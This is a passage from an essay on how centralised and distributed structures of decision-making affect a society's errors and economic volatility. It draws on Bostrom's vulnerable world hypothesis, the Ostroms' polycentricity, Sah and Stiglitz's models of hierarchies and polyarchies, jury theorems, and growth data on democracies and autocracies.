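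A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), confirms that models of cascades generally predict poor decisions and fragile mass behaviour. Conformity that depends on punishment is less fragile and tends to grow stronger as more people join. Chinese provincial leaders copied one another's farm reforms in the early 1980s partly because they feared a purge, and a published crop trial would not have made it safe to stand out.

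### Races that nobody can stop alone

Sometimes people all keep doing something they know is harmful. Suppose a thousand factories share a river. Each can save £10,000 a year by dumping its waste in the river, but that waste does £20,000 of damage, spread evenly among all the factories. A factory bears only £20 of the damage it causes, so it gains by dumping whatever the others do. If they all dump, each saves £10,000 but loses £20,000.

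Critics can do little by publishing these figures, because the owners already know them. Competition makes the problem worse, because a factory that stops dumping has higher costs and may lose customers. Cautious banks likewise risked losing business to bolder ones before the 2008 crisis.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes more dangerous cases in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead shown a 1% chance of ending all life, and that scientists needed ten more years to settle the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler might not wait and Germany would be the only country with the bomb.

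The development of the atomic bomb suggests that a race can continue after the rivalry that started it has ended. Many scientists justified their work on the bomb by the danger that Germany would build one, but they continued after Germany's defeat.

A common authority can stop the dumping by forbidding it, which is a good argument for a rule about the river but not for letting the same authority decide what the factories make. In arms races, the competitors are themselves central governments. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on those states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Concentrating more power within each country would not remove its reasons to race the others.

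Rivals can also make a race less dangerous without a common ruler. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were hard to find, so each had less to gain by attacking first. But the race continued, and their combined stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom reports that some scholars think the world avoided nuclear war only through a good deal of luck.

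### Competition for the wrong prize

Competition rewards whatever helps competitors win, which may have little to do with good decisions. Politicians need votes, and newspapers need readers. A newspaper that blames a new cigarette tax for a wave of burglaries may sell more copies than one that prints the revenue figures, even if the tax has nothing to do with the burglaries. If so, the newspaper that printed the figures may close or start to copy its rival.

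Elections can reward early popularity in the same way. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite studies of American presidential nominations which found that good poll results make people like a candidate more, other things being equal. A candidate who does well in an early state can gain support elsewhere for that reason alone. Competition for attention can also be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a blogger seeking page views who explains how anyone could use a new laboratory result for mass destruction.

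Central selection has this problem too, because candidates who pay for coaching are also competing for the wrong prize. A society with several contests has some protection, since a politician who is good at winning votes may still lose in court, and a drug company that is good at advertising may still fail a clinical trial. A society can also change what a contest rewards, as it did by making drug trials compulsory. Before that, a company could profit from a useless drug by persuading doctors to prescribe it. The protection from having several contests weakens when the winners of one can write the rules of the others, for example if an elected government can appoint and dismiss judges as it likes.

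### Mistakes too large to survive

People can learn from a mistake only if enough of them survive it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. The method would eventually get out, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and anyone who knew it could publish it without the others' consent. The second danger is related to what he calls the unilateralist's curse. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be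 thousands of people worldwide. Competition could not correct this, because any one of them could destroy a city however well everyone else behaved.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

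Bostrom thinks that general protection against dangerous discoveries would require extremely effective policing, probably through constant surveillance, and strong global governance. Governments might have to build both in advance, because a discovery could leave them only hours or days to respond. He estimates that monitoring everyone with cameras and AI would cost less than 1% of world output if the annual cost per person were $140.

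Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Central authorities can also make mistakes too large to survive. In 1954 the American government tested a hydrogen bomb that its scientists expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would be inert contributed to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test was secret, so independent physicists had little chance to check the calculation beforehand.

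Sah makes the same point about economies. If a country's wealth or credit falls below some threshold, it may take many years to recover, and one bad dictator can push it that low in a short time. Since results vary more under centralised rule, a centralised country is more likely to fall below the threshold, even if its decisions are as good on average as those of other countries.

Bostrom concedes that a world government would create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology took hold, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal something better. He also warns that constant surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. His more modest proposals seem easier to defend. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order,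 so that laboratories would not need their own machines. That would centralise one dangerous step and leave biologists free to choose their own research.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Hanson has the opposite long-term worry. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that humanity has become too uniform to correct its worst social norms. He thinks cultures improve when there are many of them and the bad ones disappear. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine or disease often destroyed those that adopted harmful norms, and their neighbours took their place.

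Hanson thinks all of these conditions have since changed. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so norms go out of date faster. Activists also change norms on purpose, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the new norms will help a culture survive. National cultures absorbed the peasant ones, and the world's elites now share a single culture that others copy. Cultures also rarely die now, because of peace and wealth.

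He applies this to norms that people find hard to break alone, not to technology or business, where one firm can try something new and the rest can copy it. A couple can easily buy a different washing machine, but having five children is harder in a society that arranges its housing, careers and schools for families with one or two. Low fertility is his main example. He expects population and the economy to peak and then decline, while small, insular and fertile religious groups such as the Amish, which have been doubling every twenty years, come to dominate within a few centuries.

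Someone who accepts this mechanism can still question what Hanson counts as a mistake. He calls a norm maladaptive if the people who hold it leave fewer successors, but a norm that helped a culture conquer its neighbours may have made its members miserable. Hanson answers that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants must first have descendants. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the norms that survived famine and war were good by any other standard.

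The old process also corrected errors very destructively, by killing or absorbing the people who held bad norms. Mill's alternative was to change norms by argument, and Hanson gives little reason to think that argument always fails. He also does not measure how fast norms are drifting, and his examples other than fertility, such as excessive spending on education, are open to dispute. He admits that he has no attractive solution. Splitting the world into many isolated cultures would restore variety but greatly reduce innovation.

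Even a weaker version of the argument is a problem for Bostrom's remedy. If people need to see other ways of living to notice what is wrong with their own, a world government that made countries more alike could hide slow mistakes while preventing sudden ones. The cascade model gives another reason to worry, because elites who copy one another add little new evidence about whether a norm works.

### The Ostroms' polycentric order

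The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom looked for an arrangement between a single authority and unregulated rivalry. Many reformers of their time wanted to merge the overlapping local governments around American cities, which they considered chaotic and wasteful. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal of a single dominant centre "Gargantua". They argued that a polycentric system, which has many formally independent centres of decision, need not be less efficient.

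Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) traced the term "polycentricity" to Michael Polanyi. In a polycentric order, people or organisations act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected these rules. Aligica and Tarko, in their own *Polycentricity*, also include rules in their definition, and add that each centre has only limited powers.

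Ostrom did not think that every such system works well. He gave three conditions for efficiency:

1. Each unit of government should match the scale of the effects it deals with. A town can look after its own street lights, but a river needs an authority that covers everyone along it.
2. Units should be able to cooperate where they would all gain, as when several towns share a crime laboratory.
3. Some other body should be available to settle conflicts between them.

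The system's survival also depends on a political condition, that no single group comes to dominate all the places where people make decisions. Power can never be completely equal, because somebody must enforce the rules. Ostrom's solution, which he took from the American founders Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, was to divide the power of enforcement too, so that those who apply the law are also subject to it.

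These conditions address some failures of competition better than others. An authority for the whole river could forbid the dumping and let each factory find the cheapest way to comply. Independent districts could avoid a cascade if the shared rules required them to publish their test results as well as their decisions. But the rules would not necessarily stop parties and newspapers from competing for the wrong rewards.

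In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016), Michael McGinnis, a political scientist in the Ostroms' tradition, examined how polycentric systems fall short of the ideal. He reports that in the American metropolitan areas the group studied, people in more polycentric systems felt safer and were happier with relations between the police and their community. But organising so many bodies takes time and money, and some groups have fewer resources than others to take part. Citizens may also struggle to tell which official is to blame for a failure, which makes a bad official harder to remove, an objection Popper also raised to coalition governments.

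Arms races between states are the hardest case, because no existing body both covers all the competitors and can settle their conflicts. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, one superpower could fill this gap if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, but Ostrom's political condition rules that out. A world body whose institutions checked one another might satisfy both writers, but it would have to be strong enough to disarm a nuclear power, and every nuclear power would have reason to resist its creation.

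## How the structure of decisions changes the errors a society makes

Even in a polycentric system, someone has to decide which steps a town may take alone and which need its neighbours' consent. Letting towns act alone allows more bad projects to go ahead (false acceptances), while requiring consent blocks more good ones (false rejections). Simple arithmetic shows when each arrangement does better.

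### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and passes the ones it likes to a higher bureau, which makes the final decision. In a polyarchy, two firms examine projects separately, and either may adopt a project, even one the other has rejected.

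Suppose each evaluator approves a given project with probability p, independently of the other. The hierarchy adopts the project only if both approve it, which has probability p². The polyarchy rejects it only if both reject it, so it adopts the project with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the results are as follows:

| | Good projects adopted | Bad projects adopted |
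|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |

The evaluators are equally able in every row, so a society can change the mistakes it makes without finding any wiser people.

Which structure is better depends on how much a bad project loses. Suppose half of all projects are good, and that a good project gains 1 while a bad one loses L. Out of 100 good projects, the polyarchy adopts 32 more than the hierarchy, but it also adopts 42 more out of 100 bad ones. It therefore does better only if 0.32 is greater than 0.42 × L, so L must be below about 0.76.

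Sah and Stiglitz explain this by looking at projects with mixed reviews. Both structures adopt a project that both evaluators like and reject one that both dislike. When the evaluators disagree, the polyarchy adopts the project and the hierarchy rejects it. In the example, bad projects get mixed reviews more often than good ones do, so adopting every project with mixed reviews is worthwhile only if failures do fairly little damage.

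If only one project in five is good, the polyarchy does better only when L is below 0.19. Most new ideas fail, but a polyarchy can still do better at choosing among them, because a company that backs a failed invention loses at most its investment, while a successful one can return many times as much. Sah gives the example of photocopying. When it became feasible, almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see an attractive market for it. If there had been only one such company, it would probably have turned photocopying down. Examples like this are easy to remember because the invention succeeded, while few people record the bad ideas that a second company backed after another had rejected them.

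Evaluators may also adjust their standards to the structure they work in. A firm in a polyarchy has reason to be stricter, because nobody will check its approvals and other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees. In an example from Sah and Stiglitz where gains and losses are equal and everyone adjusts in this way, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good, which reverses the earlier result. When bad projects heavily outnumber good ones, the best standard is so high that no bad project can pass, even though many good ones fail too. A second chance can then help only good projects. This depends on their assumption that an evaluator's error can never exceed a certain size. If a bad project can occasionally look superb, no standard will keep out every bad project.

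### Committees and vetoes

A society can also choose a structure between a polyarchy and a hierarchy. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies a committee of n members that adopts a project when at least k of them approve. If one approval is enough, the committee adopts the same projects as a polyarchy, and if it requires unanimity, it adopts the same ones as a hierarchy. The table shows three evaluators with the same abilities as before, and again assumes that half the projects are good and a good one gains 1.

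| Approvals needed | Good projects adopted | Bad projects adopted | Best rule when a bad project loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 66% | less than 0.22 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | between 0.22 and 2.03 |
| All three | 51% | 3% | more than 2.03 |

Majority rule is the best way for a committee to decide over a wide range of stakes. Sah and Stiglitz prove that it is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and when adopting every project would on average bring neither gain nor loss. A committee should require more approvals as bad projects become more common or cause larger losses.

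However, committees require more reviews, because every member reviews every project. In the example, that means three reviews per project. A hierarchy of three needs about 1.9 on average, because the upper levels never review what the lower ones reject, and a polyarchy needs about 1.7, because the reviews stop as soon as somebody approves.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a polyarchy in which any unit can veto a project adopts the same projects as an ordinary hierarchy. If ten bodies judge projects as accurately as those in the example, they will approve 97% of bad projects when any one of them can go ahead alone, but only 11% of good projects when all ten must consent.

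### Stopping a bad project

So far L has been a fixed number, but the loss from a bad project depends on how soon somebody stops it. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies*, argue that it is too early at the start to know whether a new idea will work, and that under central funding it may later be "too late to stop".

Some invented figures illustrate their reasoning. Every project needs 0.5 for research and 3.5 for development, and brings in 5 when finished. A good project is complete at that stage and gains 1. A bad one needs another 3, so finishing it costs 7 and loses 2. The inventor can tell after the research stage that the project is bad, and stopping then would lose only 0.5.

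A central funder finds it hard to make the inventor stop. By the time it learns that the project was not worth starting, it has already spent 4, and spending 3 more will bring in 5, so it makes sense to continue. An inventor who gains personally from completing the project can foresee this and keep quiet after the research stage. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, because the funder cannot credibly refuse more money.

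Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, review models in which having several funders solves the soft budget constraint problem. The original funder may have no money left. A new funder knows less about the project and would take a share of any return, so the original funder has less reason to supervise the project. An inventor who expects both to refuse does better to stop after the research.

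We can apply these two losses to the earlier example with two evaluators. The table shows the total gain from 100 good and 100 bad projects.

| | Bad projects run to completion (L = 2) | Bad projects stop after research (L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 46 | 59.5 |
| Polyarchy | −6 | 70.5 |

The polyarchy goes from losing money to being the better structure, even though its evaluators are no better at choosing projects. Who should make a decision therefore depends largely on how easily a society can reverse it. Hayek's producers can drop a method that fails, so it makes sense to let many of them experiment. The case for requiring several people's consent is much stronger for Bostrom's black balls, because nobody can undo their invention.

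Central funders can try to compensate by screening projects more carefully before they begin. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, find that this screening delays innovation and leads officials to reject promising projects. It should work best where the science is well understood. Maskin and Xu suggest that this is why the Soviet Union did better in aerospace, where engineers knew the relevant physics from the start, than in computing, where the science was new. The contrast fits the theory, but two industries are too few to establish it, and they differed in other ways.

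Whether a bad project stops depends on whether the people in charge can expect someone to pay for continuing it. Private ownership does not guarantee that it will stop. Maskin and Xu note that the American government bailed out failing savings and loan institutions. They also cite an argument that Chinese local governments had tighter budgets than the central government and so could not rescue loss-making enterprises.

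Repeated small decisions can also correct errors of communication. Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, simulated numbered agents who had to line up in order. In the centralised version, everyone reported a number to a coordinator, who assigned all the places at once. In the decentralised version, neighbours compared numbers and swapped places if they seemed out of order. When agents sometimes reported the wrong number, the decentralised version produced a better order but took longer. Veetil argues that this is because a false report to the coordinator can also push other agents out of their proper places, while a false report to a neighbour does only local damage. But the neighbours had 1,000 rounds to undo bad swaps, and the coordinator had only one round. A coordinator who could ask again would presumably have corrected some mistakes too.

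### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy gives every idea another chance, which becomes dangerous when nobody can undo an action. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful and each of N members independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the polyarchy formula with N evaluators instead of two. If ten people each have a 5% chance of misjudging the step, there is about a 40% chance that somebody takes it.

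Errors arise in this model because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, not because anyone is selfish or biased in favour of acting. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

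The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If each of ten people can block a good step and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although many of those vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest misjudgements.

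They suggest that people share their evidence, or leave the decision to one person or a vote. If the ten people in the example acted only when at least six agreed, the chance of a mistaken step would fall from 40% to about three in a million, provided that their errors were independent. People who cannot communicate can each become more cautious. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but with four potential actors, each should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In 1974 American microbiologists took a more practical approach, agreeing to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. A conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines for resuming it.

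Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support a general rule against acting alone, since dissenters and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, makes this its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that a bias towards acting alone may have done some good in earlier societies by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

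Their hardest example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Criticism often depends on someone willing to act without their colleagues' agreement. Suppose ten officials know that a ministry has concealed a failed harvest, and each has a 5% chance of telling a newspaper. The chance that at least one of them does is again about 40%, but this time the public benefits.

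It therefore seems reasonable to let anyone criticise a decision but to require wider consent for actions that nobody can undo. Publishing a criticism can itself be irreversible. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb works because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Their article challenged that elite, but it could also have helped more countries build the bomb.

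### Juries and shared mistakes

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is independently more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which makes about 65%. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Adding people has the opposite effect when any one of them can act alone, because the outcome then depends on the most extreme opinion rather than the middle one.

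The theorem applies to errors of judgement. If voters want different things, there may be no answer that is right for all of them. Its other weakness is that it assumes voters' errors are independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that voters can make the same mistake without influencing one another, because they heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. A secret ballot doesn't prevent these shared errors.

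The table compares three groups in which each voter is right 60% of the time on average. In the middle row, the voters share evidence that is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading. In the last row, the shared evidence is misleading in half of cases, and each voter is right 90% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading.

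| | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Evidence misleads in 20% of cases | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Evidence misleads in 50% of cases | 60% | 54% | 50% |

In the middle row, eleven voters do almost as well as eleven independent ones, so a small group might not notice the problem. But a group of any size can be right at most 80% of the time. *Jury Theorems* says that such a group "cannot beat the facts". In the last row, adding voters makes the decision worse, because a large group almost always follows the evidence, even when that evidence is misleading.

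Correlated errors also weaken a hierarchy's checks. Let ρ be the correlation between two evaluators' decisions on projects of the same kind, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The chance that both approve a project is then p² + ρp(1 − p). With ρ at 0.5, the hierarchy in the first example adopts about 20% of bad projects instead of 9%. The polyarchy adopts 88% of good projects instead of 96%, because the second firm is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. If ρ is 1, both structures decide exactly as a single evaluator would, so the second evaluation is wasted. Correlation also weakens the unilateralist's curse. If ten people always make the same judgement, the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step is 5% instead of 40%.

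A society that wants better majority decisions should therefore look for voters with different sources of information, not just more voters. A hundred advisers who all consult the same AI model could be little better than one. Discussion gives voters more evidence but also makes their judgments more alike. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the evidence is sound, but one persuasive false report can mislead everyone.

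### Diversity and ability

Adding people with different views can also lower the average ability of a group. If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If two more voters join who are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. A supporter of rule by experts could use this to argue for a small electorate, although somebody would first have to identify the experts reliably.

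The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known argument on the other side, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". They imagined people searching for the best solution to a hard problem, each using a different method and taking over where the last one got stuck. They proved that, under certain conditions, a group picked at random from a large pool beats a group of the best individual performers. Because the best performers tend to use similar methods, they tend to get stuck in the same places, and a random group is more likely to include someone who can improve on the solution.

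*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the theorem's conclusion follows almost trivially from its assumptions, and that the advanced probability theory in the proof makes a simple fact look deeper than it is. Hong and Page assume that wherever the group gets stuck, somebody in the pool can improve on the current solution. A large enough random group will then include everyone it needs, while the best performers may be nearly identical. The paper also presents an "ability trumps diversity" theorem, in which the more able group wins under different assumptions about the two groups.

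The criticism seems right about what the theorem can support. The theorem shows that a random group can beat a group of top performers, but it gives no reason to expect this of actual voters and experts. It also leaves out the difficulty of recognising a better solution, because it assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better. People who argue about a war or a tax often disagree about that. The more modest point about correlated errors still holds. A ministry choosing a fifth adviser may gain more from a competent agronomist than from another excellent economist trained like the first four.

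### Why centralised societies may vary more

The same mathematics underlies Sah's comparison of leaders with investment managers and the conjecture that performance varies more in centralised societies. Suppose a country has n equally powerful leaders, each leader's results have mean μ and variance σ², and the country's performance is the average of those results. If the leaders' results are independent, the variance of the country's performance is σ²/n.

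Imagine that a leader chosen at random produces growth of 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If results follow a bell curve, a country with one leader grows by between −2% and 6% about two-thirds of the time. With fifty independent leaders, the standard deviation of their average result falls to about 0.6 points, and the range narrows to 1.4% to 2.6%.

If every pair of leaders has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which approaches ρσ² rather than zero as n grows. With fifty leaders and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, roughly the same as with three independent leaders. Unequal power has a similar effect. If one of fifty independent leaders holds half the power and the others share the rest equally, the country is about as volatile as one with four equal leaders. Counting the people in office can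 therefore greatly exaggerate how widely a country has spread its risks.

Centralisation can make leaders' abilities more alike. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, model managers who choose their successors. Suppose a good manager picks a good successor 80% of the time and a bad manager does so 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good, whether two managers each choose their own successor or one of them fills both posts. But when one manager fills both posts, the chance that both successors are bad rises from 11% to 15%, and the chance that both are good rises from 44% to 48%.

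The conjecture makes no prediction about average performance. The mean is μ however many leaders there are, but only because the model assumes that all leaders come from the same pool and that neither arrangement is more efficient. A centralised country's mean could be higher if it selects its few leaders more carefully, or lower if leaders whom nobody can remove begin to serve themselves. The variance formula can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

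Centralisation can change average output even when leaders are equally able, depending on how their abilities combine. Sah and Stiglitz show that it lowers expected output when a second good manager adds less than the first, as might happen if either could run the organisation alone. It raises expected output when a second good manager adds more than the first, for instance if one incompetent manager can ruin the other's work. A finding that democracies grow faster than dictatorships on average would therefore neither confirm nor refute Sah's conjecture. Testing it requires comparing how widely growth varies under each kind of government.

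## Growth and disaster under constrained and unconstrained rulers

Economists usually test Sah's conjecture by comparing democracies, whose rulers must win competitive elections, with autocracies, whose rulers need not. This comparison is only a rough stand-in for one between distributed and centralised power, since a party committee can restrain an autocrat and an elected president can ignore a weak parliament. Growth here means the change in output (GDP) per person.

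Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varied more in autocracies than in democracies, both between countries and over time within each country. The best and the worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. According to economist Bryan Caplan's Bet On It post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance of growth in their data was 4.5 times higher in dictatorships.

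In *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018), the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen found the same pattern over a much longer period, using data on more than 180 states going back to 1789.

Each observation in the table below is one country's average annual growth over one decade. A country counts as a democracy if it began the decade with competitive multi-party elections and let at least half of its adults vote.

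| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth, 1800–2009 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Variance of growth, 1800–2009 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Variance of growth, 1990–2009 | 5.5 | 23.1 |
| Decades with negative growth, 1990–2009 | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Decades with growth above 10% a year, 1990–2009 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

For 1990 to 2009, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 2.3 percentage points in democracies and 4.8 in autocracies. That gap is unusually large, since over the whole two centuries the variance in autocracies was only about 1.6 times that in democracies. The end of the Soviet Union explains part of the gap, because former Soviet republics dominated the list of worst performers in the 1990s, and several were among the best in the following decade as they recovered.

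The pattern also reversed between 1900 and 1939, when democracies grew more slowly on average and their growth varied more. The First World War hit several of them, and they then struggled through the Great Depression. Dividing power within a country may do little to protect it from a war or slump that comes from outside.

### When leaders die in office

A difference in spread does not show that rulers cause it. Comparing growth under successive leaders can mislead, because growth also affects who stays in power. American presidents, for example, are more likely to win re-election during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, leaving out assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke. The timing of a heart attack has nothing to do with the economy,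 so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause.

Jones and Olken's data covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Illness killed 65 leaders in office and accidents killed 12. They had enough information to study 57 of these deaths, and for each one they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after.

The death of a good leader should reduce growth and the death of a bad one should raise it, so the average change could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. It was in fact almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether the changes were unusually large in either direction:

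1. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4.
2. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher than that, which adds about 4.5.
3. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, the extra variance is twice the variance of leader quality, because each comparison involves two leaders.
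4. Leader quality therefore has a variance of about 2.2, and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points of growth a year.

This is a large effect. An extra 1.5 points a year for 25 years would make a country about 45% richer.

The effect was concentrated in autocracies, where the standard deviation was about 2.1 points, and was strongest in those with no political parties or no legislature. Jones and Olken could not detect an effect in democracies. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In both countries, a major change of policy seems to have come only after the ruler died.

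Two checks support the method. Growth in earlier years did not predict when leaders died, and Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in growth when they moved the dates of death back by five or six years. The result for democracies is less certain, because each group contains few of the 57 deaths and two other ways of classifying countries gave some sign of an effect in democracies as well.

### Why good leaders are hard to identify

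If autocrats can do so much good or harm, foreign donors might hope to find and support the good ones. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the same region at the same time and with growth under the country's other leaders. They then reduced each estimate according to how much of it was probably luck.

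Of the 646 leaders who had complete data and spent at least three years in office, only 44, or about 7%, had an effect on growth distinguishable from zero. Lee Kuan Yew and Park Chung Hee were among the 26 with a positive effect, and Idi Amin was among the 18 with a negative one. Deng Xiaoping was in neither group, because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon had negative estimates, partly because Europe was growing faster at the time.

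Average growth in office is a very poor measure of a leader's quality. Easterly and Pennings simulated leaders whose true quality they knew, with realistic amounts of luck. Judging these leaders by average growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming they were all equally good gave an error of 1.5 points. The best available method reduced the error only to 1.3 points.

Average growth is a poor measure of leadership because luck affects it more than the leader does over a normal term. If annual growth has a random component with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, luck alone typically moves a five-year average by about 2.2 points (5/√5), which is more than the typical difference between leaders. Lasting features of a country, such as its geography, also add error.

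These results are compatible with those of Jones and Olken. The 57 deaths together can show that leaders matter even though any one leader's record is too noisy to judge, just as a medical trial can show that a drug saves lives without showing which patients it saved. Easterly and Pennings themselves estimated that leader quality has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, close to the earlier figure.

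They do cast doubt on the contrast between autocracies and democracies. They put the standard deviation of leader quality at 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that could be due to chance. Democratic leaders made up 27% of the sample but 36% of the leaders with a detectable effect (16 of 44), because growth is steadier in democracies, which makes a leader's influence easier to see.

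Their method also makes a leader whose reforms last look less exceptional, because those reforms raise growth under later leaders too. Easterly and Pennings accept that this may be unfair to Deng.

The findings weaken the argument that a centralised country can choose its few leaders with great care, at least if it judges them by economic results. Voters have the same difficulty judging leaders, but they need less information. If results follow a bell curve, the simulation's figures imply that average growth would correctly classify a leader as above or below average about 64% of the time. That might be enough for Popper's voters, who only have to do somewhat better than chance and can change their minds at the next election, but it is a weak basis for giving someone power for thirty years.

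### Whether democracies grow faster on average

Democracies' greater stability does not appear to come with slower growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run. Most of that gain appears over about 25 years, which amounts to roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

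Dictatorships often collapse during a recession, which makes democracy's effect on growth hard to measure. As Daron Acemoglu explained to MIT News, a new democracy may spend several years recovering from a slump that began before it existed. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* therefore allows for each country's output in the previous four years. It reports similar results when it uses regional waves of democratisation to predict a country's change of government. The paper links the gain to greater investment, schooling and health.

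Even a 20% gain explains little of the difference between rich and poor countries. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that the democracies in the sample were about four times as rich as the other countries.

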